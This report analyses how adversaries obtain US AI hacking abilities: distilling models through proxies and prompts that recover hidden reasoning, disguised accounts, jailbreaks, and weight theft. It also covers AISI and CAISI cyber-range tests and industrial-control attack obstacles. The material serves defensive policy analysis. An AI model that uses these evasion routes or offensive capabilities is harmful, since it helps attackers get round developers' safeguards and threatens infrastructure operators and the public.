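The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers that strip out user information, and through a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hide the customer's location. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When an American firm blocked one pathway, their software switched to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* described prompts that asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover reasoning that its developer keeps hidden.

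The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They think the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them.

Beijing rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, pointed out that the ministry hadn't disputed any of the allegations about particular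 companies, or the technical account of how they disguised their requests.

The evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models without permission is fairly strong. The developers can see the traffic on their own services, and their accusations match those of the agencies. Some details in the advisory are careless. It lists American models that, according to the agencies, DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of the DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

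How much the Chinese models gained is much less certain. Just Security had raised the same question about campaigns disclosed in February. The abilities that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly copied include legal work, writing, mathematics, software engineering and agentic functions, but not hacking. Software engineering and agentic skills carry over to hacking, so the copying could still have helped, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

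Distillation can start almost as soon as a model goes on sale. The agencies allege that Moonshot took significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios made the same charge in June, the month Anthropic released Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. If both accounts are right, Moonshot was collecting Fable 5's answers within weeks of its launch.

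Distillation is limited to models that outsiders can reach and to what those models will produce. Anthropic blocks Fable from most hacking tasks, so a developer distilling it would get plenty of good code but few demonstrations of an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a company that did nothing else, but Chinese developers also train their models in other ways, and copied skills can give that work a higher starting point.

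The agencies urge American firms to look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance or a single subscription with as much traffic as a whole company. They want firms to share what they find with each other, with cloud providers and with resellers, because a campaign spread across several services may look harmless on each one.

They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. This could work well against a company that trains on millions of answers and can't check them all. The Next Web objected that a firm will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who will then get worse answers without knowing it. That would be a serious problem if the customer were, say, an engineer checking a substation's settings. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that an earlier version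 of the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories at all.

### Disguised accounts and the June 2026 order

Hackers can use an American model without copying it, but they need an account in someone else's name, a connection that hides their location, and a way around the model's refusals. The grey market that serves Chinese developers can supply the first two.

Disguised accounts give hackers the same model as everyone else with almost no lag, but the developer can cut them off at any moment. A unit that planned to shut down American ports during a war over Taiwan would be relying on an American company not to notice, so disguised accounts are better suited to preparing an attack than to carrying it out.

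Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a largely automated hacking campaign. There is far weaker evidence that China has gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 for a select group of organisations that could use it to fix security holes. In June, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. The source didn't identify the group or explain how it might have gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter in their discussions.

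That suspicion may have contributed to an order the US government gave Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The order, which the government has not published, told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US and including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking. According to The Record's *Anthropic says US government forced it to disable cybersecurity AI models*, this was apparently the first use of such export powers on AI models, as opposed to chips or other hardware.

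Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, The Free Press Journal reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can also affect Anthropic's customers, because their internal tools and agents may send requests to the model automatically or let foreign staff use it indirectly.

The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that somebody had warned the government of a jailbreak for Fable 5 and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

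The government eased the restrictions after two weeks by letting Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had added new safeguards against cyber misuse. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

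A nationality rule is poorly suited to this route because it shuts out honest foreign customers but would let through a Chinese officer using an American's stolen identity. A firm can do better by monitoring what its users ask for. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It says that outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic made that claim while defending its own product, and it also wrote that someone would probably find such a jailbreak eventually. A firm can restrict its most dangerous models to customers whose identity it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it then also depends on those customers' security.

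### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model as freely as an open-weight one. Stealing the weights requires access to the developer's most protected systems, through hacking or an insider, and a way to get a very large file out. The thief also needs suitable chips and enough engineering skill to run an unfamiliar model. China has all of these except, perhaps, access to the developer's systems.

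No public evidence shows that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The Cipher Brief article describes two lesser breaches, neither of which involved the theft of a finished model. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI designs. A year later US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. These cases show that both outsiders and insiders can reach sensitive material. Chinese hackers have also broken into Microsoft, the State Department and the telephone companies. Some experts quoted in the article doubt that commercial security products could keep a determined state out of any internet-connected company.

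Theft is the only one of the five routes that could put an adversary ahead of the American public. Developers use and test their strongest models internally before releasing them, and an adversary could steal one at that stage. The article warned that Chinese hackers might know more about these unreleased models than US officials did.

Firms have more control over the theft of model weights than over any other way adversaries obtain models. They can reduce the number of people and machines that handle the weights, keep the file encrypted, and limit how fast data can leave the network. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A thief could copy it out in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. Capping outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second would stretch that to about nine days, giving the security team more time to notice. The government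 can help by warning firms about particular hacking groups. The Cipher Brief article also proposed making AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with a federal agency responsible for it.

### The earliest route

An adversary needs only one route to work at one firm. The date on which it obtains a given capability is therefore the earliest across all routes and all firms:

T = min *t*(*f*, *r*)

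Here *t*(*f*, *r*) is the date on which the adversary could obtain the capability from firm *f* by route *r*. A route that security closes completely has no such date, so the calculation excludes it.

In this hypothetical timeline, Firm A, the leader, builds a model with some dangerous hacking ability in month 0. Firm B builds an equally capable one in month 2, and another developer publishes an open-weight equivalent in month 5. The adversary can obtain an unsecured firm's model as soon as it exists.

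| Firms with secure models | Route through A | Route through B | Open-weight model | Adversary obtains the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | month 0 | month 2 | month 5 | month 0 |
| A only | closed | month 2 | month 5 | month 2 |
| B only | month 0 | closed | month 5 | month 0 |
| A and B | closed | closed | month 5 | month 5 |

If A secures its model and B doesn't, the adversary waits two months and takes B's model, however good A's security is. If both firms secure their models, the adversary waits five months for the open-weight model. Securing only B's model causes no delay, because the adversary can take A's in month 0. Each firm's spending on security is therefore worth more when the other firm is secure, which is an argument for common standards. Neither firm can delay the adversary beyond month 5 without also slowing down the open-weight model.

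In practice, security lowers the chance that a firm loses its model but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the adversary has a 50 per cent chance of obtaining B's model in month 2 and otherwise waits for the open-weight model in month 5. If A has a 60 per cent chance of losing its model in month 0, the adversary's average wait is 0.4 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5) = 1.4 months. If A cuts its risk to 10 per cent, the average rises to 3.15 months. If B also cuts its risk to 10 per cent, the average rises to 4.23 months. These averages assume that the two risks are independent, which they wouldn't be if both firms relied on the same flawed software.

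The routes also affect one another. If the open-weight developer had been distilling A's model, better protection at A might delay the open-weight release from month 5 to month 7. The adversary would still get the ability in month 2 unless B were also secured. Securing both would make the adversary wait until month 7, but utilities would benefit only if they used the extra months to fix something.

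The June order was a small test of the rule. It cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's two models for more than two weeks but left GPT-5.5 on sale. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the order didn't delay adversaries' access to that ability. For anything only Mythos could do, the order blocked access through Anthropic's service, but it would not have affected a group that had already stolen the weights.

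## How far Chinese models trail US models at hacking

An adversary that cannot get an American model has to wait for Chinese models to reach the same hacking ability. The best evidence on how long that takes comes from two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST), which have given Chinese and American models the same hacking tasks. Those tasks involve ordinary software and office-style networks, not industrial equipment.

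### Calculating the lag

Testers score the adversary's model, find the earliest US model that scored at least as well, and count the months between the two release dates. In symbols:

*L* = *D*(*x*) − min *D*(*m*), over all US models *m* with *S*(*m*) ≥ *S*(*x*)

Here *x* is the adversary's model, *D* is a release date and *S* is a test score.

Suppose US models released in November, February and April scored 40, 55 and 75 on a test, and a Chinese model released in June scored 50. The February model was the first US model to score at least 50, so the lag is four months.

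Small differences in score can change the estimated lag a lot. If the Chinese model had scored 56, only the April model would have matched it, and the lag would have been two months. If it had scored 40, the lag would have been seven months. In practice, testers usually look for a US model with a similar score, so the estimate also depends on what they count as similar.

The calculation gives the lag on the day the Chinese model comes out. If no better Chinese model appears for three months, anyone relying on the existing one falls three months further behind.

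### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's first public estimate of this gap came out in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed American models. AISI chose these two because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model when it came out.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking a website or breaking cryptography. AISI considered 18 suitable for a technical person with little security experience and 25 suitable for an apprentice. Another 19 called for three to ten years' experience, and 8 for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

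GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The second part used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens.

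GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, so its lag on this test was a little under seven months. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when new, so DeepSeek's lag on the range was more than seven months. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's two results, so it applies to the best open-weight model, not to Chinese models in general.

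A longer lag on the range is to be expected, because a long attack gives a model more chances to fail. Suppose one model completes each step 98 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. They look similar on single tasks, but over 32 steps without retries, the first would finish 52 per cent of its attacks and the second only 3 per cent. Real agents can retry, which narrows the difference, but a small weakness still reduces success more in a long attack than in a short task.

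AISI gives the range result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they lost track of a long plan. A human operator or a better harness could help a great deal with keeping track of the plan, but probably less with missing skill.

The Chinese models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek at $0.28. AISI ran the Chinese models through other providers, so these figures are estimates. Even so, an attacker with a fixed budget could make dozens of attempts with DeepSeek for each one with Opus, and could still succeed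 if most of them failed.

AISI's study probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to suit them. The ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results also couldn't show whether Chinese models would repeat the two big American advances of April 2026. That month Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it in 2 of 10, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. GLM-5.2 had matched the US models from before those advances.

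### Kimi K3 and exploit development

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, CAISI (2026) published the results of joint tests with AISI, in which Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best American models.

The testers used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each ExploitBench task, the model receives a real flaw in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for intermediate stages, starting with crashing the software. The table's average ExploitBench score for the top US models comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

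| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Top US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The difference was clearest at the last stage of ExploitBench, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The top US models reached this stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's lag on this measure could not be given in months because it had not yet reached that stage.

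Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the range in 1 of 10 attempts. CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone first gave it initial access. By August, four closed models had also completed the range, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

These results were preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the two institutes could run, so CAISI based its overall rating of the model on ExploitBench alone. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which was the right choice for measuring ability. The US scores therefore reflect what the developers' own staff could do with the models, but an ordinary customer would run into refusals.

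The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 may have been so much weaker at exploits than on general benchmarks because these safeguards limited what Moonshot could distil. That is plausible, but the gap could also have a cause unrelated to distillation, such as an American developer spending more on training for hacking.

### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates fall in roughly the same range. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability.

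| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 models | open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ranges | just under 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrow tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, "The Last Ones" | more than 7 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | overall estimate | 6–7 |

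Some of the differences come from the choice of models. AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. This works as a comparison of China with the United States only because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. AISI's method would exclude any stronger closed model that a Chinese company might have.

The gap also depends on the skill tested. CAISI had earlier tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. On MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning, Kimi scored 89.3 per cent, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 (89.8) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (90.2). On CVE-Bench, a test of attacking websites through known flaws, it scored 50.5 per cent, against 65.6 for GPT-5 and 66.7 for Opus 4. Opus 4 had come out in May 2025, so Kimi trailed by at least five months on both tests. The lag was probably longer on CVE-Bench,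 where Opus 4 was well ahead and an older US model may already have matched Kimi's score.

The gap on this test also depends on what counts as a match. If one complete attack on "The Last Ones" is enough, Kimi K3 was three months behind Mythos Preview. If a match requires completing the attack in at least 3 of 10 runs, as Mythos Preview did, Kimi K3 had not caught up with April's US models when it came out in July.

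The lag also depends on the day it is measured. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good at narrow tasks as an American model from November 2025, which put it five months behind when it was released. By early June 2026, before GLM-5.2 appeared, an attacker using V4-Pro was nearly seven months behind. The average lag over time will therefore be longer than the lag on release days, even if both are calculated from the same scores.

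The best-supported estimate is that the best available Chinese open-weight model trails US models at hacking by four to seven months. The upper half of that range seems more relevant to infrastructure, because a long attack through a network is more like an exercise on a cyber range (a simulated network) than a set of separate puzzles.

### Zero Energy

The gap looked very different in December 2026, when AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate route for the attacker to find.

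The models had to gain administrative control of the research network. They started with a connection to the company's network but no login. AISI gave them the goal and no further guidance.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

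The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than only trying known techniques in turn. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It matters for attacks on real networks, which have no planted solution to find.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would have been against a real company with the same design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, listed them:

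- AISI made an error in setting up a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.
- The network had automatic security software but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond.
- AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
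- The machines lacked the latest updates, and OpenAI's safeguards were off.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. This could make it easier or harder to attack than a real network, because cloud services add defences, while old equipment and careless users often give attackers a way in.

The router error weakens the claim that the models could have broken in from the starting point AISI intended. It probably doesn't explain why both Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since all three attacked the same range. The missing security team is a bigger problem for applying the result to a utility, because a competent team would have plenty of time to detect a 15-hour attack if it produced enough suspicious activity.

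*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, against 94 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, the two models scored about the same, at 52 and 51 per cent. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because the two evaluations used different targets, and Zero Energy had the setup error and the missing protections.

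OpenAI rates a model "Critical" only if it can either (1) find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or (2) plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. AISI's results are good evidence for the second ability on a simulated network without defenders. They don't cover the first, which concerns many real systems.

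### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

A week later AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports tests of the two models on three new ranges. The easiest, Doing Life, is a small company network with the protections ordinary security guidance recommends, such as antivirus software on every machine. The attacker starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps.

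Martin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Faisal reported in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 step 19. In a harder version, the model started outside the network with no login and had to get in through a vulnerable website. Kimi succeeded once in 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Both models failed all 12 of their attempts at Zero Energy.

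Ten attempts are too few to rank two models this close together. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 3 to 56 per cent for 2 in 10. Kimi could be somewhat better than Mythos 5 or much worse. The Zero Energy results are much clearer. A model that failed all 12 attempts probably has a true success rate below 27 per cent, and one that succeeded in all 12 probably has a rate above 73 per cent.

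Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months later, in October. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held", but it could be longer for two reasons. Moonshot didn't publish the weights until November, so a hacking unit that wanted to run the model privately had to wait until about five months after Mythos 5's release. Epoch AI also noted in June that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on Doing Life, Kimi was six months behind.

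In July, AISI had left open whether Chinese open-weight models would catch up with the American advances of the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro did, at least in attacks on simulated networks, and it took about as long as earlier models had. AISI did not test exploit development, so the model may still have the weakness Kimi K3 showed on ExploitBench.

The three ranges show the difference between a model being capable enough for an attack and matching the best US models. Both countries' models can complete Doing Life, so the American lead doesn't protect an organisation with similar defences. OpenAI's newest models could complete Zero Energy but Kimi could not, so the lead matters a great deal for an organisation defended like that, but only while it lasts. Most American water utilities probably have weaker defences than Doing Life.

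### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag measures time and says nothing about how much American models improve in that time. If Chinese models always match American ones from *L* months earlier, and American models improve by *g* points a month, the gap in ability is:

gap = *L* × *g*

When *g* doubles, the gap doubles, even though *L* hasn't changed.

CAISI's scale for comparing models shows what this means for an attack. On that scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 per cent chance is odds of 1.) Take a constant lag of five months and two invented rates of improvement:

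| American improvement per month | Gap after a 5-month lag | Best US model's chance on a hard task | Chinese model's chance on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 200 points | 50% | 24% |
| 80 points | 400 points | 50% | 9% |

The Chinese developer is five months behind in both rows, but in the second row its model fails far more often at tasks that US models can only just complete.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. In April the best American model completed "The Last Ones", a weakly defended network, in 3 of 10 attempts. By November two American models were succeeding every time on a network that AISI had designed to have no known way in. The best Chinese open-weight model failed there every time, though its lag had hardly changed. AISI doesn't score its ranges on a common scale, so nobody can say how many points the gap grew by.

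A test that is too easy can make Chinese models seem to be catching up when they aren't. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so future American models can't score any higher. Chinese models can still rise from 32 per cent, which would narrow the gap on that test even if the gap in hacking ability stayed the same or grew.

A wider gap is little comfort to defenders, however, because Chinese models have also improved quickly, and whether they can carry out an attack depends on their own ability rather than on how far they trail US models. In June the best open-weight model stalled about a third of the way through an attack on a weakly defended network. By October the new leading open-weight model could sometimes complete an attack on a network with ordinary protections.

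### When GPT-6 Astra's abilities might become freely available

An open-weight model might be able to solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027. This rough projection is based on a lag of four to seven months and an assumed September 2026 release for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI still described as upcoming in August. The table also includes GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, and the ten-month lag at the top of AISI's range for 2025.

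| US model | Release month used | Plus 4 months | Plus 7 months | Plus 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 |

All of these dates fall in 2027, and the NCSC also thinks open-weight models will probably match today's best closed ones during that year, according to an assessment that AISI cited and Martin reported. But AISI and the NCSC are both part of the British government and work together on the ranges, so the NCSC may have used the same lag to reach its date rather than confirming it independently.

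There are two reasons to expect a later date. The leap from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was large, and Chinese developers may need more chips or better methods to repeat it. OpenAI's safeguards also make the model's hacking abilities harder to distil. But AISI could have made the same points in July about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Moonshot caught up with that generation on roughly the usual schedule.

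An earlier date is also possible. Moonshot or a competitor could already be training a much stronger model, and a single clever improvement to a harness might be enough to solve this one range. January 2027 is the early end of what past lags suggest, and the first half of 2027 is the most likely period. Utilities that plan for the end of 2027 would be assuming a longer lag than any AISI has measured since 2025.

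The projection is about models that anyone can download. A state that steals GPT-6 Astra, or uses it through disguised accounts, does not have to wait for those models to catch up.

### What the public comparisons leave out

The lag would be longer if it were measured from the day an ability first existed rather than from the model's public release. OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities before it released the model, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch. American developers and some allied officials therefore have access to each new ability weeks or months before the public does.

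Moonshot, too, must have had a working Kimi K3.1 Pro before October, and Chinese state hackers might have been able to use it then. If so, they trailed Mythos 5 by less than four and a half months. There is no public evidence that they used it early, and no reliable way to estimate how much the two kinds of early access offset each other.

The tests also leave out the best harnesses. AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 in the same general-purpose agent setup, which compares the models fairly but is a poor guide to what a hacking force could do with them. A state could give a retrained model tools that no outsider has seen and run many copies at once. The NCSC expected in its 2025 assessment that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to get the most out of AI in advanced operations in the near term. China and the United States are both in that group, and the tests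 can't show which of them has the better system.

Less capable attackers have harnesses too. In November, the NCSC attributed much of a rise in AI-assisted attacks to widely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Most of those frameworks began as tools for testing a company's own defences.

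AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which may be the most important omission where state hackers are concerned. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average without help. An experienced operator who could take over at step 18 and then hand the work back might finish the attack, even with a model that scored far behind in the tests. The American lead would then be smaller in attacks with human operators, the kind China's hackers actually carry out, than in fully automated ones.

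The last omission is discoveries that developers decide not to publish. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before announcing them. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

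Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance. Anthropic announced on 8 December that it would no longer let any customer use Claude to help break encryption. Martin wrote that this followed reports that the National Security Agency was pressing AI companies to restrict such research.

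Cryptography protects the remote logins and software updates of many industrial systems, so a practical attack on it could affect utilities even if their own software had no flaws. Only the companies and a few governments know the details that determine how serious this attack is. No benchmark covers it, and outsiders have no score or date from which to calculate a lag. Chinese developers might have already made the same discovery and kept it quiet. If they haven't, and the usual lag of four to seven months runs from the announcement, they would make it between April and July 2027, or perhaps sooner now that they know there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

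## From network access to physical disruption

AISI's simulated attacks on company networks end when the model has taken over the computers it was told to reach. At a utility, that level of access usually wouldn't stop the pumps. To stop them, attackers would still have to get into the control network, learn how unfamiliar equipment behaves, and prevent the staff from undoing their changes.

An attacker with no industrial knowledge can still cause physical disruption by attacking a company's office network, if the company responds by shutting down its operations. In May 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel. They are not known to have touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution, and filling stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel.

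### Obstacles between the office and the pumps

Attackers first need a link between the two networks. SecurityWeek reported that at one water utility, an intruder's AI model identified a system close to the industrial side without being asked to look for one, but every attempt to log in failed. SANS, a security training organisation, found that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact where networks were poorly separated, but that the same intrusions were slower and easier to manage where separation was good.

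Industrial equipment varies much more than office computers do. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper for Georgetown's CSET, Cary and Cebul pointed out that one company can make the same product in two factories with very different control systems. The devices may also use obscure proprietary protocols. Ten companies held 67 per cent of the global factory automation market in 2019, so attackers will meet the same makes repeatedly, but experience with one device only partly carries over to others.

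AI can reduce the work of adapting an attack, though the adapted attack may not work as intended. Researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on one WAGO controller to a different WAGO controller, as Kovacs reported in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (2026). The process took hours and ended with the controller out of action. That might satisfy an attacker who only wanted an outage, but one who wanted to use the controller to run a pump would have failed.

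Attackers also have to understand the physical process, which is slow to learn. According to Cary and Cebul, attackers have spent up to seven months inside a target before acting.

Safety equipment limits the physical damage a cyberattack can cause. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and hackers can't reach it because it isn't connected to a network. Hackers can attack safety systems that are on a network, but they can easily make mistakes. In 2017, hackers got into the safety system of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia, but an error in their malware made the system shut the plant down, and they lost their chance to cause physical damage. In 2014, malware that was only gathering information was reportedly discovered because it triggered an emergency shutdown at another plant.

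A shutdown is the safe outcome at a refinery, but at a water or power utility it is also the harm the attacker wanted. Safety systems therefore protect equipment and lives better than they protect the supply of water or power.

The staff are the remaining obstacle. Attackers can blank the operators' screens, but the operators will then know something is wrong, which leaves the attackers little time. Showing false readings gives them more time but is much harder, because the false system has to respond believably when an operator tries to change something. Even if an attack succeeds, the disruption may be brief. Ukrainian crews ended the 2015 blackout within hours by closing breakers by hand, and attackers may lose access once the utility discovers them.

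Most attackers have made little progress toward physical disruption. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky, quoted in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), described many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". In one campaign, which the incident response firm Profero attributes to an Iranian state-directed group, an intruder changed the password on a food plant's central controller and locked the operators out, which takes almost no knowledge of how the plant works.

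### PLCBench: from a controller to a lasting effect

An AI agent might supply some of the missing knowledge. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether agents that already had network access to a PLC could use it to cause a lasting physical effect.

The researchers, from Zhejiang University and two other universities, used four real PLCs made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. They connected each one to simulations of four industrial processes: a single tank, a heating process, a process that combines liquid level with temperature, and four linked tanks. The simulation sent sensor readings to the PLC, the PLC ran its normal control program, and its commands changed the simulated process.

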